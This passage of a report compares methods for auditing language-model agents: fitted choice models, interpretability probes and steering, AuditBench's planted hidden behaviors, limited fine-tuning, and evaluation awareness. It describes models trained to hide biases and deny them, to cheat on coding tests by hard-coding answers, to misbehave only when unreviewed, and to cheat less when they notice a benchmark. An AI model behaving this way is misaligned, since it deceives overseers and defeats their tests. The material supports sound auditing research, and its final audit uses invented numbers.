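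They then calculated the average activity that went with each button and followed one game round by round. The evidence favored button C until about round 11 and button A afterward. At high effort, the activity was closest to C's average through round 11, then briefly closest to B's, and stayed closest to A's from round 14. At low effort, it stayed near C's average for the whole game. Both patterns match the fitted memory.

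Guiomar and colleagues call the result correlational, and it comes from a single game. The activity measure is also not fully independent of the behavior, because its reference points are averages over the rounds in which the agent chose each button. Activity near button A's average may mean little more than that the agent is about to choose A. Any model that predicts the choices well would then match the activity too. The task allows a better test because it sometimes hides the best-looking button. If the activity were closer to the hidden button's average when the agent chose another button, that would be evidence of a belief separate from the choice.

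In their control, a probe trained at one level of effort had an R² near zero at the other. An auditor who builds a probe for a model in one mode therefore can't assume that it works in another. Fitted parameters may not carry over between modes either.

### Locating time preference in a small model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used several methods to find where Qwen3-4B represents time preference, including activation patching, which copies part of the model's activity on one prompt into its run on another and checks whether the choice changes. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network, and an attention component in layer 24 stood out. The same region also carried an unrelated variable, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, so it isn't a dedicated center for patience.

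A probe read time preference best at layer 26, where it was right 99.2 percent of the time. To change the preference, the researchers added a steering vector, a fixed pattern of activity that pushes the network toward long-term or short-term answers. The vector multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4 at layer 22, but its effect was much weaker at layer 26. The layer where a variable is easiest to read may therefore be a poor place to control it. The researchers also couldn't make the vector much stronger, because increasing its strength by a fifth made the model's writing worse.

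About half the time, the same model picked a payment that couldn't arrive by the deadline, despite its precise internal signal. The 99.2 percent therefore doesn't show that the model handles time well.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the effect of steering by how strongly the model favored long-term completions, which leaves open how steering relates to the discount rate, k. An experimenter could fit k at several steering strengths, using questions that vary the wait and the premium separately. If k fell steadily as the vector pushed harder toward the long term, that would be good evidence that k and the vector reflect the same process.

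### Units that follow the chance of success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for reward signals in models as they solved mathematics problems. They defined the value of an unfinished solution as the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there. To estimate it, they let the model finish the solution many times from the same point. If 30 percent of the continuations that start just before a paragraph succeed, and 70 percent of those that start just after it do, the paragraph's prediction error is 0.40, ignoring discounting.

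They found that less than 1 percent of a layer's units were enough to predict the value, and called these units value neurons. A similarly small set predicted the errors. They called those dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors. Setting the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single layer to zero cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2 percent to 20.3 percent, averaged over the four layers they tried. Removing the same number of random units left accuracy at 74.6 percent. They tested factual questions in only one of the layers, and accuracy there hardly changed.

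Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with unusually active units. One of their own comparisons gives this concern some support. Removing units chosen by a standard pruning method that accounts for activity size cut accuracy by 27 points in one layer, though it did much less damage in the other three. Answers to factual questions are also short, so the effects of damage to the network have less time to accumulate.

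These prediction errors concern the model's chance of solving a problem, while a fitted δ concerns the payoff of an option. Their shared name doesn't show that the same units are involved in both. Recording the dopamine neurons during a bandit task would test this directly. The method for estimating value is useful even without the neurons, because an auditor who can make a model continue from a partial answer can calculate these prediction errors from behavior alone, without relying on a choice model that could be wrong.

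Demircan and colleagues, by contrast, had to choose a learning model before they could search Llama for its prediction errors, so a mistake in that model could have misled the search. A feature that correlates with the errors of Q-learning may correlate better with those of a learning model nobody tried. They partly addressed this in the grid task by comparing Q-learning with a myopic learner, and the Q-learning errors matched the activity better in most blocks. When rival choice models predict the same behavior, an auditor could likewise compare how well each predicts the activity. For an agent with open weights, this comparison may be the most valuable thing interpretability can add to a fit.

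### Finding behaviors that nobody has named

An auditor often doesn't know which trait to look for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches the company uses: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which someone actively searches for problems. A choice experiment with a fitted model is a fixed test and can only measure the traits its designer included in the model.

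In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well different tools help with the open-ended search. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One behavior was secretly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. They planted each behavior using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the copies not to confess in one of two ways, which gave 56 models.

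The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and had one extra tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of target and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
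| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, but they need more access than a chat window gives. Text completion, for example, sends raw text without the usual user and assistant markers, which a chat-only service doesn't allow. An outside auditor with ordinary access might therefore be closer to the first row.

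White-box tools helped on some targets. For document-trained models with weaker training against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though two black-box tools reached 15. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Having the target write user messages exposed this behavior in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 for another, and the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

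These figures depend on the investigator as well as the tool. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Honesty steering made targets admit to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. A stronger investigator might make better use of the internal evidence. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer internal traces than a flaw that develops gradually, so real cases could be harder.

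Every target in the benchmark had a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would flag a harmless model. That rate matters in a real audit, especially when the investigator is allowed ten guesses.

*AuditBench* doesn't test parameter estimation, and a slot-machine task would probably have revealed none of the 14 behaviors. A choice experiment becomes useful after the discovery, when the auditor wants to know how large the effect is. For the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, the auditor could submit essays of varying quality from people with varying employers and fit

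P(praise) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × quality + b₂ × Anthropic)

The ratio b₂/b₁ is the extra quality an outsider's essay would need to get the same treatment, and it doesn't depend on how noisy the model's answers are.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to test for hidden behavior. They built five models that misbehaved only when the prompt said that nobody would review the replies. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. The researchers then trained both the misbehaving models and the controls on blatant examples of the bad behavior, adjusting only about 5 percent of the parameters. The models that already had the behavior learned it faster than the controls.

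The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behavior, but has to guess the behavior to write the examples. The method also worked on a publicly released model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. Training with 5 percent of the parameters recovered 64 percent of the effect of full training for this behavior, and none of it for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. They measure how fast the model learns during training, while its weights change, so their measure has no direct connection to a fitted α.

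### Rare triggers and agents that notice the test

A fitted parameter averages over the situations in the experiment, so it will usually miss a behavior that depends on a rare condition. If an agent ignores losses in only 1 context out of 1,000, an auditor who tries 20 contexts has a 2 percent chance of including one where it happens. Running each of the 20 contexts 10,000 times doesn't raise that chance. Interpretability has a similar problem, because a feature that responds only to the rare condition may not activate on any prompt the auditor tries. A search for unusual prompts, or training of the kind Kane and colleagues used, is a better approach to finding such behavior.

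Bandit tasks also have the disadvantage of looking like psychology experiments. Language models are trained on text about such experiments and may recognize them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation.

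Noticing a test doesn't always change a model's behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, on long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

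One newer model may react more simply. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs of a task with a tempting shortcut, and in 7 percent after the experimenter added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days, and its author calls it very tentative.

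These experiments concern safety and cheating, and it's unclear how far they apply to slot-machine tasks, where an agent has less reason to hide anything. But the profiles that Abels and colleagues set by instruction show that a language model can produce a chosen level of altruism. An agent that guessed the purpose of a choice experiment could probably produce reassuring parameter values too. An auditor can check for this by copying Hsu and Arnesen's design and running the same task with no stated purpose, with the true purpose and with a false one. If α changes between these versions, it reflects how the agent responds to being tested.

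Interpretability can help detect a model's awareness of being tested when the model doesn't put it into words. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of them, the internal readouts linked this awareness to a choice the model made. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic published little on how the model would have behaved without that awareness. Because this is a question about behavior, answering it requires another experiment with the model's choices.

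### Access, cost and typical errors

The methods differ most in what they need from the provider and in the kind of statement they can support.

| Method | Access | Statement it can support | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted choice model | prompts and replies; answer probabilities help | how strongly a known factor affects choices in a given task | the equation leaves out a habit or strategy |
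| Open-ended investigation | prompts, ideally raw text completion | this behavior exists, with examples | the investigator never thinks of the right situation |
| Reading internal activity | weights or activity | the network carries this variable | the network doesn't use it, or the variable has the wrong name |
| Changing internal activity | weights | this pattern affects the choices | the change damages the network in general |
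| Limited fine-tuning | a fine-tuning service and comparison models | the model already leans toward this behavior | the model learns the example format easily for another reason |

A choice experiment with 200 runs of 100 choices requires 20,000 requests. If each request includes 200 tokens of instructions and 15 tokens for each past trial in the run, the input totals about 19 million tokens. If the agent reasons before each choice, its output will usually cost more than its input. Fitting the cognitive models takes minutes or hours.

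Interpretability can also take little computing power and time when the model is small. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran all but one of their analyses of Qwen3-4B on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory, and they estimate that someone could repeat the whole project in two weeks. Demircan and colleagues studied the much larger Llama 3 70B and trained a separate autoencoder for each of 80 blocks in each experiment. The need for skilled work is probably a bigger obstacle than the computing. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their white-box tools too long and noisy to use, and had to filter it several times before an investigator could work with it.

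For most outside auditors, access determines which method they can use before cost does. Of the white-box results above, only Anthropic's review of its own model came from a closed commercial model. An outsider can fit a choice model to any agent that answers prompts. They can also test an open model with both methods and use the result to judge how far to trust the fit on other agents, although two models that choose alike may work differently inside.

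### A short audit

Suppose a company wants a language model to download files from two unreliable servers and worries that the model will stick with one that keeps failing. An auditor tests whether the model learns less from failures than from successes. The auditor can send prompts but cannot access the weights.

The auditor starts with three short histories. In each, the model has used server X once. The first history reports a success and the second a failure, while the third says that the log of the result is missing. The prompt also says that servers of this kind work about half the time. The auditor sends each history 2,000 times and swaps the servers' names in half of the requests. These are invented results:

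| Result of the first download | Chooses X again | Log-odds | Change from missing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 86% | 1.82 | +0.82 |
| Missing | 73% | 0.99 | |
| Failure | 65% | 0.62 | −0.38 |

The model chooses X more often even when it has no information about how the first download went, so it has some tendency to repeat its choices. Without the middle row, the auditor might have mistaken this tendency for a failure to learn. If both servers start with a value of 0.5, the success adds 0.5βα⁺ to the log-odds of choosing X and the failure subtracts 0.5βα⁻. Dividing the size of the second change by the first cancels β and leaves α⁻/α⁺, which is 0.46. The two changes differ in size by 0.44, with a standard error of 0.13, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

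The model may instead have ignored the statement about the servers. If it expected X to work only 31 percent of the time, a success would be a surprise of 0.69 and a failure a surprise of 0.31. Equal learning rates would then produce the same table. The auditor can ask the model in separate requests how often it expects a new server to work. An answer near 50 percent would support the original reading. The model might also treat a missing log as a sign of failure. Rewording the third history would help rule this out.

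One past download can't show what happens after several failures in a row, so the auditor also collects 100 full runs in which the better server changes from time to time. The candidate models have one or two learning rates, each with and without a habit that builds up gradually. Before fitting the real choices, the auditor runs parameter and model recovery tests on all four models. Afterward, the winning model has to reproduce how often the agent stays with the same server after one, two and three failures. If it can't, the auditor should report the switching rates and leave out the fitted α⁻.

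So far, the result applies to one prompt, so the auditor repeats the three histories with 20 other cover stories, such as restaurants, suppliers and search tools. Suppose failures have the smaller effect in 17 of them. If both directions were equally likely for each story, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 400 attempts. The auditor then adds true and false statements of the test's purpose to check whether the model behaves differently when told what the test is about.

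An auditor with access to the weights could also look for a feature that tracks the prediction error and switch it off. If the responses to success and failure both shrank while the tendency to repeat stayed the same, that would be good evidence that learning and habit are separate processes in this model, but it would not change the ratio of 0.46.

If the checks succeed, the report to the company could read: "When choosing between two unreliable servers, this version of the model, at its default settings, responded about half as strongly to one failure as to one success. Failures had the smaller effect in 17 of 20 other settings." The report should also give the model version, the date and the prompts. It should not call the model optimistic or say that it ignores failures, because a failure did make the model less likely to use X again.

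The company could reasonably respond by forcing a switch after three failed downloads. The auditor would need records of the same model's programming work to tell whether it will keep retrying a bug fix that doesn't work.
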